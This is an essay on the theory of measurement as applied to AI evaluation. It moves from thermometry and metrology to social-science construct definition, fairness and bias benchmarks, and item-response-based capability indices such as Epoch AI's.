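Chang argues that scientists make progress through epistemic iteration, using inherited methods they aren't sure of to get results that later correct those methods. For example, to find the temperature at which mercury freezes, Henry Cavendish had to assume that mercury contracts regularly all the way down to its freezing point, which nobody had shown. Later Claude Pouillet, using a cooling paste of solid carbon dioxide and ether, compared an air thermometer, several alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which turns a difference in temperature into a voltage. Their results converged on about −40 °C. Each instrument was open to doubt, but it would be a strange coincidence if instruments that worked so differently were all wrong by the same amount.

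Theory entered the process in the same way. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a temperature scale that did not depend on any particular substance. He derived it from Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines and revised it after James Joule's work on the conversion of energy. Nobody could measure a temperature with the theory alone, so Joule and Thomson did experiments to connect the abstract scale with real gas thermometers. Scientists had needed thermometers to develop the theory, and they could then use the theory to correct small errors in their best thermometers, which arose wherever a real gas departed from the theory's ideal gas.

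The reasoning is still circular, but on this account the circularity is harmless because each pass improves the fit between the instruments and the theory. Only someone who insists on starting without any assumptions will find the process unjustified.

### From a reading to a result

Tal distinguishes an instrument's indication from a measurement outcome. The indication is the instrument's final state, such as the digits on a display or the ticks on a questionnaire. The outcome is a claim about the object being measured. In *Measurement in Science*, Tal gives the example of the claim that an object's mass is 20 ± 1 grams with a probability of 68%. People infer the outcome from the indication, using a model of how the object, the instrument and the surroundings affect one another.

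Even measuring with a tape depends on a model. Steel grows by roughly 12 millionths of its length for each degree it warms. If the maker marked a steel tape at 20 °C and a builder uses it in the sun at 40 °C, each metre on the tape is 0.24 mm too long, and a beam that measures 5 metres on it is really 5.0012 metres long. Carpenters can ignore this error, but an engineer who can't needs a law of thermal expansion and a thermometer to measure a length.

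Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, applies the distinction to AI, treating a benchmark score as an indication and a model's capability as the outcome. The two can differ widely. Suppose a chatbot answers 70 of 100 four-option multiple-choice questions correctly. If it never guesses, it can answer 70% of such questions. If it guesses at random whenever it doesn't know, it probably knew 60 answers and guessed 10 of the other 40 correctly. If it also memorised the answers to 20 of the questions during training, it got 50 of the 80 new questions right, probably by knowing 40 and guessing 10, so it can answer only 50% of such questions. The indication is 70 in all three cases. Anyone who reports 70% as the chatbot's ability has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that it neither guessed nor memorised any answers.

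Evaluators can check such assumptions, for instance by writing new questions. *Measurement in Science* describes two general requirements for a model of this kind. Its assumptions must fit what is known about the quantity, which gives some assurance that we are measuring the right thing. The measurement outcomes must also agree across different instruments, surroundings and models, which suggests that they reflect the object rather than the instrument. Neither requirement involves comparing two objects directly to see which has more of the quantity, as Campbell wanted.

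### One concept of measurement

If measuring always involves inference, there is less reason to reserve the word for physics. In *Measurement Across the Sciences*, Mari, Wilson and Maul (2023) propose one concept of measurement for both physical and social science, with temperature and reading comprehension among their main examples. They define measurement as a process that people design to get information, in the form of values, about a property of an object. The property need not be a quantity. A good measurement must be objective, so that the result reflects only the intended property, and intersubjective, so that the result means the same to everyone.

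The book compares a test question to an imaginary thermometer that only shows whether the temperature has passed a certain point. One of these thermometers gives little information, but several set to different points can place an object's temperature between two neighbouring values. Questions of increasing difficulty can place a reader's ability in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because readers make mistakes and lucky guesses, so the calculation also needs a probabilistic model, such as Rasch's.

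Physicists make results intersubjective through calibration. A factory checks its gauges against a standard, which a laboratory has checked against a better one, and so on up to a primary standard. Metrologists, who study measurement, call this a traceability chain. The chain for mass used to end at a single metal cylinder, the prototype of the kilogram. Scientists found that its mass had drifted, and since 2019 the definition has relied on a constant of nature. National institutes keep their own standards, compare them regularly, and publish the differences.

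Maul, Mari and Wilson (2018), in *Intersubjectivity of Measurement Across the Sciences*, ask whether skill at chess could have a chain like this. We could rank newcomers by having them play a fixed series of increasingly strong opponents, much as Mohs ranked minerals by scratching them. But human opponents improve with practice, so Maul and colleagues suggest using computer programs as the opponents, because programs stay the same and anyone can copy them. Epoch AI's index similarly uses two chatbots to fix its scale.

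For reading comprehension, test questions take the place of the standard opponents. Researchers can define a scale by one test, then extend it to a bank of questions from which anyone can draw a new test, and finally to several separately built tests whose results all fit one model. At that point the scale no longer depends on any single instrument. Maul and colleagues see no structural obstacle to this, but observe that few people in the human sciences make a sustained effort to get that far.

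They state openly that their argument depends on people having defined the property well and on the instrument responding to nothing else. These are large assumptions for reading comprehension, and satisfying them is most of the problem in measuring fairness. Michell's objection to relying on the fit of Rasch's model applies here too.

### What physics has that AI evaluation lacks

Tested laws connect temperature to the pressure of gases, the length of steel beams, the voltage of thermocouples and the efficiency of engines. A faulty temperature scale would therefore cause errors in many places, and somebody would notice them. In a foreword to the book by Mari and colleagues, Robert Mislevy, who works on educational measurement, writes that physical measurement earned its authority "the hard way". He thinks a reading is valuable because it places a single event in a network of regular relationships.

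Laws can even help people correct their measurements. According to Dalton's law, the weights of elements in chemical compounds stand in whole-number proportions. The law at first conflicted with some of the best measurements available, and chemists improved their techniques by assuming it was right. Nobody has a law like this for toxicity that researchers could use to work out what else must change if a chatbot becomes twice as toxic.

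AI evaluators also have few shared standards. Two laboratories that grade toxicity with different LLM judges could calibrate the judges on a common set of replies with agreed grades. That would make their results consistent, but it wouldn't show that the agreed grades were right.

If a chatbot gets 70 of 100 questions right, the standard error from the limited number of questions is easy to calculate and comes to about 4.6 percentage points. Metrologists also allow for vagueness in the definition of a quantity, which they call definitional uncertainty. For example, "the speed of sound in air" has no exact value until someone specifies the air's composition, temperature and pressure. The definitional uncertainty in the word "toxic" is much harder to estimate, and it could easily exceed 4.6 points.

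Perrier describes current AI evaluation as "a sort of wild-west" of results that nobody can compare, and proposes a theory of measurement that would combine the mathematics of scales and probability with the methods of metrology and psychological testing. The theory divides an AI system into five layers: the hardware, the software that runs on it, the model itself, the model's behaviour on tasks, and its interactions with people and other systems. Engineers can already trace a chip's energy use to international standards, but at the other end, evaluators have to infer something like alignment with human values from many indirect signs. Perrier suggests that everyone who reports a measurement should declare which systems it covers, how the numbers represent them, and which changes of scale would preserve the meaning. These declarations would reveal many cases where evaluators have averaged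 ordinal grades, which give only a ranking and so don't support averaging.

Perrier has so far only outlined the theory and acknowledges several obstacles. There may be no single ranking of systems, systems may change while people are measuring them, and a result from one setting may not hold in another. For vague concepts such as understanding, Perrier asks above all for a procedure that others can repeat. Repeatable results would be easier to compare, but they can still be wrong, as with a bathroom scale that always adds 3 kg. Perrier also makes the stronger demand that measurements be coherent and predict well, which would count as evidence that the attribute is real.

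### Is fairness like temperature before thermometers?

Before thermometers, people told hot from cold mainly by touch and had no exact definition of temperature. They built crude instruments anyway, which helped them sharpen the concept, and the sharper concept helped them build better instruments. Fairness may now be where temperature was in 1600. If so, it is unreasonable to demand a finished definition or a known true value before anyone tries to measure fairness, because the same demand would have prevented the invention of the thermometer.

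This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the coordination problem rules out measuring fairness. But thermometry also depended on people being willing to trust instruments over their senses. In winter an iron railing feels colder than a wooden fence, but we accept that both are at the same temperature because we can explain why they feel different. If a hiring program got an excellent fairness score and people who knew all the facts still found it unjust, most of us would doubt the score. Measurements can change minds about fairness by revealing facts, as they did when Obermeyer and colleagues showed whom the hospitals' model was passing over, but people still have to judge whether those facts are unfair.

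Regnault's principle of single value fits fairness poorly as well. If two thermometers in the same bath give different readings, at least one is wrong. But a hiring program may turn down equal shares of men and women while making more mistakes about the women. A measure of rejections will then show no gap between men and women, a measure of mistakes will show one, and both may be correct.

Physicists can make a vague definition more precise without wronging anyone, for example by specifying the air pressure when they define the speed of sound. But specifying what counts as fair means taking a side. Tal doubts for a similar reason that well-being questionnaires can become standardized as thermometers did. He cites the philosopher Anna Alexandrova, who argues that whether such a questionnaire is valid depends partly on ethical considerations, which vary with context. Definitions also change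 over time. Maul and colleagues note that the meaning of reading comprehension has changed significantly within a few decades, along with the things people read.

Separating a social construct into parts may make it easier to measure, as it did with heat. The everyday word "heat" covers both how hot something is and how much heat it holds. A bath of warm water gives off far more heat as it cools to room temperature than a cup of boiling water does, although the cup is hotter. Scientists made progress by separating the two and measuring each. Evaluators can likewise separate out parts of fairness, such as the gap in rejections between groups and the gap in mistakes, and may be able to measure each part very well. But physicists have a law that connects temperature with the amount of heat, so they can calculate one from the other. No such law combines the parts of fairness, so somebody has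 to decide how much each part matters.

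## The view that evaluating AI is social science measurement: from a concept to a score

Political scientists who score countries for democracy have to decide how much weight to give free elections relative to independent courts, and no law of nature determines the answer. Wallach and colleagues think that people who evaluate AI are in the same position and can learn from social scientists. Social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring ideology, democracy and media bias, which are abstract and disputed, like the concepts in AI evaluation. Careful social scientists first write down which meaning of a concept they have chosen. According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often skip this step and go straight to a test.

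Wallach and colleagues ask evaluators to define a concept such as bias or toxicity explicitly, and to give evidence that the numbers reflect that definition. They accept measurements on any of Stevens's four scales, so evaluators don't first have to prove that the concept is a quantity.

### Four levels

Their framework comes from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, who published it in 2001. Adcock and Collier thought their colleagues paid too little attention to whether reported measurements reflected the intended concepts, as Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*.

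Suppose a city council has a chatbot that answers residents' questions about parking, benefits and care, and the supplier offers a new version. Some residents have complained that the chatbot talks down to people, so the councillors want to know which version demeans people less. The council and its counts are invented, but the groups and kinds of phrase it looks for come from Wallach and colleagues.

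| Level | What it contains | In the council's case |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | All the meanings people attach to the word | Anything that a resident might call demeaning, about any group |
| Systematised concept | One explicit definition, tied to observable signs | Five kinds of phrase about three groups |
| Measurement instruments | The procedures that produce numbers | Guidelines for annotators, and a rule for adding up their counts |
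| Measurements | The results | 14 phrases in 1,000 replies |

Evaluators move down the table by systematising the concept, operationalising the definition and applying the instruments. At every level, they look for evidence that the result is valid, and they may go back and revise an earlier choice based on what they find.

Keeping the levels apart helps people see what they are arguing about. Jacobs and Wallach describe how Britain's benefits system measured a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages paid within a month of the claim. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could seem to earn £2,000 a month, and lose money they needed. The mistake was in the procedure, so people could see it without rethinking what monthly income means. Jacobs and Wallach also discuss COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its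 documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Even if the program predicted arrests perfectly, a critic could object to this definition because an arrest is not the same as a crime.

### Deciding what counts as demeaning

To define what it wants to measure, the council first has to identify the people concerned, the behaviour, the setting, and the signs by which anyone could recognise the behaviour. It chooses women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, so insults to any other group will go uncounted.

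To define the behaviour, the council might start with the researcher Su Lin Blodgett's definition, quoted by Wallach and colleagues, that text is demeaning if it has "dehumanizing or offensive associations" or otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity. Most people would agree with this, but it gives little help to someone with a thousand replies to mark. If the chatbot advises a 62-year-old woman to ask her children for help with an online form, two annotators could disagree about whether this threatens her dignity, and both could claim to be following the definition.

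Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, try to define these harms more precisely using a theory by the philosopher J. L. Austin. Austin distinguished the words a person utters, what the person does by uttering them, and what happens as a result. Someone who says "Can you pass the salt?" utters a question, makes a request, and may get the salt as a result. Corvi and colleagues analyse a chatbot's replies in the same way. They classify the harm as a result, which occurs when a reply helps to entrench a social hierarchy that gives some groups less power or status. An annotator can't see this result in the reply itself but can identify the act, such as likening a group to animals.

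Their definitions also separate acts that are easy to confuse. Stereotyping presents a group's members as alike and different from outsiders, and treats some trait as a sign of truly belonging. One of their examples is "Gay men are not very masculine". Demeaning also sets a group apart, and lowers its status, but doesn't treat the trait as a sign of belonging, as in "Obviously bisexuals are messed up". Erasure ignores or denies differences that matter socially, for example by claiming that bisexuality isn't real.

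These definitions are more precise than Blodgett's, but people could still disagree about whether the remark about gay men makes a trait a sign of belonging while the remark about bisexuals doesn't. Corvi and colleagues also hold that a reply of this kind entrenches a hierarchy as soon as the system produces it, but this link between the act and the harm is part of their theory rather than a finding. Counting replies can't show whether they change what anybody believes.

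The council still needs signs that annotators can spot. Wallach and colleagues list five linguistic patterns that researchers have associated with demeaning text: equating a group with an animal, recommending that it be treated like an animal, equating it with an object, giving it the qualities of an object, and equating it with a disease or disorder. The indicator for each pattern is the number of times it occurs in a reply, and the reply's score is the sum of the five indicators. If a resident asks for help with a complaint about a neighbour's insults, the chatbot may have to repeat them, so the definition should also say whether repeated insults count.

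Wallach and colleagues require a definition to specify whether the concept causes its observable signs or consists of them. A fever causes a high temperature in the mouth, the ear and the armpit, so a doctor who checks only two of these places loses little information. Similarly, if the five patterns are all symptoms of one tendency in the chatbot, they should rise and fall together, and leaving one out would do little harm. But if demeaning text is by definition text that contains these patterns, leaving one out changes what the council is measuring.

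### Stating what the council needs to know

Chouldechova and colleagues propose stating any measurement task as measuring the amount of a concept in instances from a population. The council has so far settled only one of these four parts, the concept.

The council can't fill in the rest sensibly until it knows what decision the result will serve. Chouldechova and colleagues admit that their framework doesn't help with formulating the task or working out which decisions the results should inform, which is a serious gap. The council has to decide whether to switch to the new version, so it needs a comparison between the two versions under the conditions in which residents will use them. The councillors agree that they would switch if the new version produced six fewer demeaning phrases per thousand replies, but not for a much smaller improvement, so the evaluation has to be precise enough to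 detect a difference of that size.

The population is therefore the replies that residents would get in ordinary use. If the council's engineers wanted to build a filter against insults, they would learn more from the chatbot's replies to people who try to provoke it. Wallach and colleagues describe both populations as legitimate for different purposes.

For the old version, the council can draw a random sample from last month's conversations if that month was fairly typical. The new version has no users yet. The council could ask it the questions residents asked the old one, but this works only for the first question in each conversation, because later questions depend on the answers people got. Wallach and colleagues mention that evaluators increasingly simulate users instead, and warn that someone must then check that the simulated users behave like real ones.

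The council also has to decide what counts as one instance. Suppose a resident asks whether disabled tenants are more trouble than they are worth, and the chatbot answers, "In many cases, yes." The reply looks harmless to an annotator who can't see the question.

### From the definition to the counts

Wallach and colleagues consider three kinds of annotator who could find the phrases. Sociolinguists are good at recognising linguistic patterns, members of the groups may notice things that others miss, and crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) cost the least but may need more training. All of them need guidelines that define each pattern and give examples and counterexamples. The evaluators should try the guidelines on a small sample first to see where annotators disagree.

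Suppose the council's annotators read 1,000 replies from each version in ordinary use, and another 1,000 from each version when testers were trying to provoke insults. The table shows invented counts.

| Pattern | Old version, ordinary use | New version, ordinary use | Old version, hostile use | New version, hostile use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equates a group with an animal | 2 | 1 | 41 | 22 |
| Recommends animal-like treatment | 0 | 0 | 12 | 5 |
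| Equates a group with an object | 3 | 2 | 38 | 19 |
| Gives a group an object's qualities | 5 | 3 | 57 | 31 |
| Equates a group with a disease or disorder | 4 | 2 | 62 | 33 |
| **Total for five patterns** | **14** | **8** | **210** | **110** |
| Calls people with disabilities "inspirational" | 9 | 21 | 10 | 15 |
| **Total for six patterns** | **23** | **29** | **220** | **125** |

With five patterns on the list, the new version looks better in ordinary use, with 8 phrases to the old version's 14. Then a disabled resident points out that the list omits a familiar kind of condescension, calling people with disabilities "inspirational" for doing ordinary things. Wallach and colleagues found the same omission in their own work in industry. When the council adds this pattern and recounts the same replies, the old version looks better, with 23 phrases to the new version's 29.

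Whether the council should add this kind of praise to its measure of demeaning text depends on the definition. Wallach and colleagues mention it as a pattern missing from one such measure, but Corvi and colleagues count it as stereotyping, which can be flattering under their definition. A council that follows Corvi and colleagues could leave the praise out of the total for demeaning text and report it under stereotyping.

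Changing the population has a larger effect on the totals. With five patterns, the old version's total is 15 times as high in hostile use as in ordinary use. Adding the sixth pattern changes the hostile-use total little, because people who try to provoke insults rarely get compliments. The new version has the lower total in hostile use with either list, so a supplier could truthfully advertise it as less demeaning based on a test that provides little evidence of what residents will see.

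Chouldechova and colleagues warn that evaluators who use provoked replies to estimate how often a problem occurs in typical use will vastly overestimate it. If the evaluators know how they chose the sample, they can correct for this. Suppose that 1% of the conversations with the old version are hostile, and that a sample contains 500 ordinary replies with 7 demeaning phrases and 500 provoked replies with 105. The raw total is 112 phrases per thousand replies. Weighting the two halves by their real shares gives

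0.99 × 7/500 + 0.01 × 105/500 ≈ 0.016,

or 16 phrases per thousand.

The council's samples are also too small. Chance typically moves a count of 14 by about 4 from one sample to the next, and a count of 8 by about 3, so a lead of six phrases could easily be due to chance. The council would need nearly 5,000 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size by the usual statistical standard. With all six patterns, it would need more than 11,000. Chouldechova and colleagues expect discoveries like this, and want evaluators to respond by revising the sampling or even the guidelines.

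These estimates assume that demeaning phrases turn up independently. Suppose that six of the old version's 14 phrases came from a single reply about older drivers, and that every other phrase from either version came from a different reply. The old version then demeaned somebody in 9 of its 1,000 replies and the new version in 8, so the new version leads by one reply rather than six phrases. The council has to decide whether it cares more about how many demeaning phrases its chatbot produces or how many residents encounter one.

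A language model could do the counting more cheaply, but it may work much better on one population than on the other. Suppose an LLM judge catches 90% of demeaning replies and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In hostile use, if 150 of the 1,000 replies are demeaning, it flags 135 of them and about 8 others. In ordinary use, where 9 are demeaning, it flags about 8 of them and 10 others, so most of its flags are wrong. This is one reason Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to recheck an instrument whenever they use it in a new context.

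### The same steps for unfairness

Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, apply this approach to a concept that is even harder to define. They break unfairness into three parts: the harm or benefit people get from a system's output, the differences between people that justify unequal treatment, and the differences that don't. Writing b for the benefit, d for the features that justify a difference and s for those that don't, a system is fair if

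F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

for every d and any two values s and s′. F stands for how the benefit is distributed, so people who are alike in the ways that matter must have the same prospects, whatever their other characteristics.

The council could use this definition to check whether its chatbot treats residents fairly when it tells them which benefits they can claim. Let b be whether the advice is complete, d the resident's level of need, and s whether English is their first language. Suppose 1,000 native English speakers and 1,000 other residents ask for advice. Of the native speakers, 800 have low needs and 200 have high needs, and the chatbot gives complete advice to 60% of those with low needs and 80% of those with high needs. Of the other residents, 200 have low needs and 800 have high needs, and the chatbot gives complete advice to 60% and 65% of them respectively. Overall, 64% of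 each group gets complete advice, so comparing only the averages would miss the 15-point gap between native speakers and other residents with high needs.

Someone might argue that need is the wrong thing to hold constant, or that a resident's command of English justifies some difference. Truong and colleagues' definition states the assumption explicitly, so people can argue about it without first reconstructing it from a formula. They don't claim to resolve such disagreements.

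### What happens when evaluators skip the definition

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks from 2020, have become standard tests for stereotypical bias in language models. According to *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), StereoSet's annotators received terms such as "Arab", "girl" or "doctor". For each term, they wrote a context and three ways to continue it: one that fit a stereotype, one that went against it and one that was nonsense. This produced 16,995 items based on 321 terms. Researchers test which continuations a model ranks as more likely. CrowS-Pairs uses pairs of similar sentences, one more stereotypical than the other.

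*CrowS-Pairs* (2020) reports that crowdworkers approved 80% of a sample of its examples but only 62% of a sample from StereoSet, and concludes that its benchmark is substantially more reliable than StereoSet.

In 2021 Blodgett and colleagues, including Wallach, published *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, an audit of benchmarks of this kind. Truong and colleagues summarise some of the faults it found: typos and missing words, pairs of sentences that differed in more than one respect, and groups or attributes that could not sensibly be compared. In an invented example, a model rates "The old driver was slow" as more likely than "The young driver was fast". Because two words differ, nobody can tell whether the model associates age with slowness or rates the first sentence higher just because one of its adjectives is more common.

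Proofreading could have caught the typos. The more fundamental fault was that both benchmarks defined stereotypes only broadly. Wallach and colleagues observe that the crowdworkers therefore had to rely on their own ideas of what a stereotype is, and these could conflict, for instance over whether a true generalisation about a group can be a stereotype. The 80% approval rate shows that crowdworkers recognised most of the examples as stereotypes in some sense, but not that they all had the same sense in mind.

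Later researchers have accepted much of the criticism. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) describes considerable noise in both datasets and follows the audit's guidelines to clean up the examples it uses. It also notes that CrowS-Pairs separates stereotypical pairs from anti-stereotypical ones, though the two sets often express the same idea with the sentences swapped.

The problem extends beyond stereotypes. Wagner, Strohmaier and colleagues (2021) complain in *Measuring algorithmically infused societies* that benchmark datasets often fail to specify or capture what they are supposed to measure, and link this to competition for leaderboard places. Truong and colleagues cite a finding that toxicity measures which ignored dialect and cultural context flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content.

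Even something that sounds easy to count needs a definition. Wallach and colleagues discuss whether a model regurgitates its training data, which matters for copyright and privacy. An evaluator has to decide how long a copied passage must be and whether a translation counts. A copied passage of 40 tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model processes) is regurgitation if the threshold is 30 tokens, but not if it is 50. Evaluators who don't state a definition still make these decisions, but only people who can read the code will know about them.

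### Asking AI to draft the definition

Writing a good definition takes time, so Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, tried having a language model define two concepts, hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy (the empathy people perceive in a chatbot). Each definition had to consist of patterns with slots to fill. One pattern for hate-based rhetoric was text that mentions a target group and expresses hate towards it, with lists of possible groups and forms of expression to fill the slots.

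They obtained drafts in two ways, both using OpenAI's o3, which was already an old model when the study appeared. In the simpler method, a single prompt explained the task and the criteria for a good definition. In the other, several AI agents divided the work. One reviewed the literature, others played a panel of experts with a moderator, and two more took turns writing and criticising drafts. For comparison, they also rewrote a definition of each concept from a published paper in the same format.

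One expert per concept then graded all three versions from 1 to 5, which took each of them about 15 hours.

| Concept and criterion | From a published paper | Single prompt | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-based rhetoric: clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hate-based rhetoric: link to observable signs | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Hate-based rhetoric: fineness of distinctions | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Digital empathy: clarity | 2 | 4 | 1 |
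| Digital empathy: link to observable signs | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Digital empathy: fineness of distinctions | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The low grades for the published definitions don't show that AI writes better definitions than scholars do. These definitions were not written for the study's format, and converting them may have lost some of their meaning. Agarwal and colleagues regard the converted versions as a lower bound. With only one expert per concept, it is impossible to tell whether a low grade reflects a bad definition or a strict grader, and the expert on hate-based rhetoric gave every version the lowest grade for clarity. Both experts were co-authors of the study, though they didn't help produce the definitions.

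Their comments are more informative than the grades. The AI drafts were often inconsistent. For example, they defined target groups by certain characteristics, then left some of those characteristics out of the list of options. One draft defined race and ethnicity circularly, as references to groups by race and ethnicity. Another detected emotional support by searching for words such as "listen" and "understand", so it would have counted the reply "I don't understand" as supportive.

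Agarwal and colleagues also labelled the same texts under different definitions and tested how well the labels from one predicted the labels from another. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the first set of labels did not help predict the second. The highest score was about 0.5, for two definitions of hate-based rhetoric. Scores between the published definition of digital empathy and the AI drafts ranged from 0.12 to 0.17. Evaluators using these definitions would sort the texts very differently, even though they would all say they were measuring empathy.

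The experiment supports using AI for a first draft that people then correct. It didn't test whether such a draft leads to better measurements, or whether practitioners would find correcting one less work than starting from nothing.

### Is it worth the cost?

Wallach and colleagues respond to the objections that evaluators have no time for this process and that existing tests more or less work. They say that evaluators can write a definition without consulting social scientists, although consulting them is probably wise when the stakes are high. They also argue that tests which "kind of work" are no longer good enough now that AI systems are so widely used. They compare their proposal to the familiar practice in computing of specifying what a system should do separately from how a particular machine does it.

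Writing a definition may also take less work than the counting. If an annotator needs two minutes per reply, the council's 10,000 replies will take more than 330 hours. All of that work would be wasted if the councillors later decided that the list of patterns was wrong.

In *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators can concentrate the most demanding work in the definition. They held six workshops with 23 people to test Corvi and colleagues' definition of erasure. The participants largely agreed with it but found gaps and unclear boundaries. After improving a definition this way, evaluators can build automatic instruments from it and apply them to many systems without repeating the workshops.

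This saves effort, but less than it may seem. A definition that works for an English-speaking council may miss insults in another language, so evaluators will have to revisit it. Automatic instruments may also fail to capture everything in the definition. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), a study with three communities, lists applying such scoring guidelines automatically as an open research problem. And definitions are rarely right the first time. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), which examines how data scientists choose what their models should predict, cites several studies in which evaluators needed multiple rounds to reconcile their idea of a concept with the scores they got.

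The case for doing this extra work rests mostly on the failures of tests that lacked clear definitions, such as StereoSet. Wallach and colleagues don't present a trial showing that a team using their framework chose a better system than a team that didn't. They think the standard of evidence should rise with the stakes. A council choosing a chatbot to answer questions about parking could settle for a short definition and a small sample, but the council should do more if the chatbot also advises people on their care.

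## The view that useful scores need no defined construct

Some evaluators choose on principle not to define the construct a score measures. They argue that a score can be useful without a definition, and that if it is useful enough, arguing about definitions may be a waste of time.

### One procedure, one concept

The American physicist Percy Bridgman gave a philosophical version of this view in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). Einstein had shown that physicists had no procedure for deciding whether two distant events were simultaneous for everybody, so the idea of absolute simultaneity had never meant anything. To prevent such mistakes, Bridgman proposed operationalism, which Stevens later applied to loudness. Operationalism reduces a concept to the operations used to measure it, so length is whatever you get by laying rulers end to end.

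If toxicity is simply the score a certain classifier gives, the classifier serves as the definition and nobody has to write one first. Any two laboratories that run it on the same replies will get the same scores.

The problem is that two procedures then measure two concepts, which Bridgman accepted. Astronomers measure the distance to the moon with light because they can't use rulers, and he thought that length measured with light should strictly have a different name from length measured with rulers. On this view, Regnault's two mercury thermometers measured different things, so the 6.5-degree difference between their readings was not an error.

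Similarly, Barmettler's questionnaire and referenda could not conflict, since each would measure its own concept. Correcting a wrong answer in a benchmark's key would replace one concept with another. And if a toxicity classifier flagged a harmless sentence in dialect, nobody could call that a mistake, though most of the classifier's users would want to.

*Measurement in Science* describes operationalism as mainly a view about what words for quantities mean. Someone can reject operationalism and still have other reasons to trust scores that lack a defined construct.

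### Scores that earn their place

Under the practical version of this view, a score is worth using, whatever it means, if it ranks systems in a stable order and predicts how well they will do on tasks outside the test. Similarly, an employer whose entrance test identifies good workers can keep using it without a theory of what it measures.

AI benchmarks do fairly well by this standard. Epoch AI compared 17 of them and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as between those from the same category (0.79). Someone who knows a model's rank on one benchmark can therefore make a good guess about its rank on another.

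Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 3 to 15, but height is little help in predicting which ten-year-olds have larger vocabularies. Likewise, a buyer choosing between this month's models can learn little about how they compare on one task from their scores on another.

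*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) merges many benchmarks into one capability number per model without first defining capability. Ho and colleagues used this number to predict METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The number explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data.

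### Finding constructs in patterns of answers

If constructs are hard to define in advance, perhaps researchers can extract them from the answers. Item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare pupils who sat different exams, does this by treating ability as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a statistical model estimates from observed answers. Its one-parameter version is Rasch's model again, written in a slightly different form:

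P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

Suppose chatbot A has taken only an easy test and got 73% right, while chatbot B has taken only a hard test and got 50%. We can't compare them directly. But chatbot C has taken both, and got 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. To keep things simple, assume that all the questions within a test are equally difficult, and set the difficulty of the easy test at 0. Turning the formula around gives

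ability − difficulty = ln(P / (1 − P)).

For C on the easy test this is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, so C's ability is 2. On the hard test it is ln(0.27/0.73), or about −1, so the hard test's difficulty is 3. A's ability is then 1 and B's is 3. B has the highest ability of the three, although its percentage is lower than A's. The model also predicts that A would get 12% on the hard test and B would get 95% on the easy one, and we could check both predictions.

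The model can also fail to fit the scores. If chatbot D gets 73% on both tests, its results imply that the tests are equally hard, while C's results imply a difference of three units, so no pair of difficulties fits both chatbots. Perhaps the hard test also requires another ability, which D has and C lacks.

Statisticians can then add more latent variables, which they call factors. In the simplest model of this kind, each chatbot's scores are

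x = Lf + e,

where x is the list of its benchmark scores, f its standing on each factor, L the weights that connect factors to benchmarks, and e the errors. If the same factor has large weights on several maths benchmarks and small ones on everything else, a researcher may call it mathematical ability. The name comes at the end of the process, whereas Wallach and colleagues want the definition at the beginning.

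### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and slope together with the models' capabilities, using whatever results exist. The original version by Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

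The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The table compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML consists of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI consists of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids.

| Capability on the index | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
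| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty better than WeirdML does, but its scores approach 100% at a lower level of capability. By the formula, models at 166 and 173 would get about 99% and nearly 100% on ARC-AGI, and 84% and 90% on WeirdML.

The best models score well above the two models that fix the scale at 130 and 150. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second of 148 models when it came out in November 2025. About a year later, its score of 152 ranked 65th of 248, and the best score was 173, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page.

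Epoch AI gives most scores a 90% interval and re-estimates everything as new results arrive, so scores can shift. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 has 164 points in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 166 in an October issue of Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

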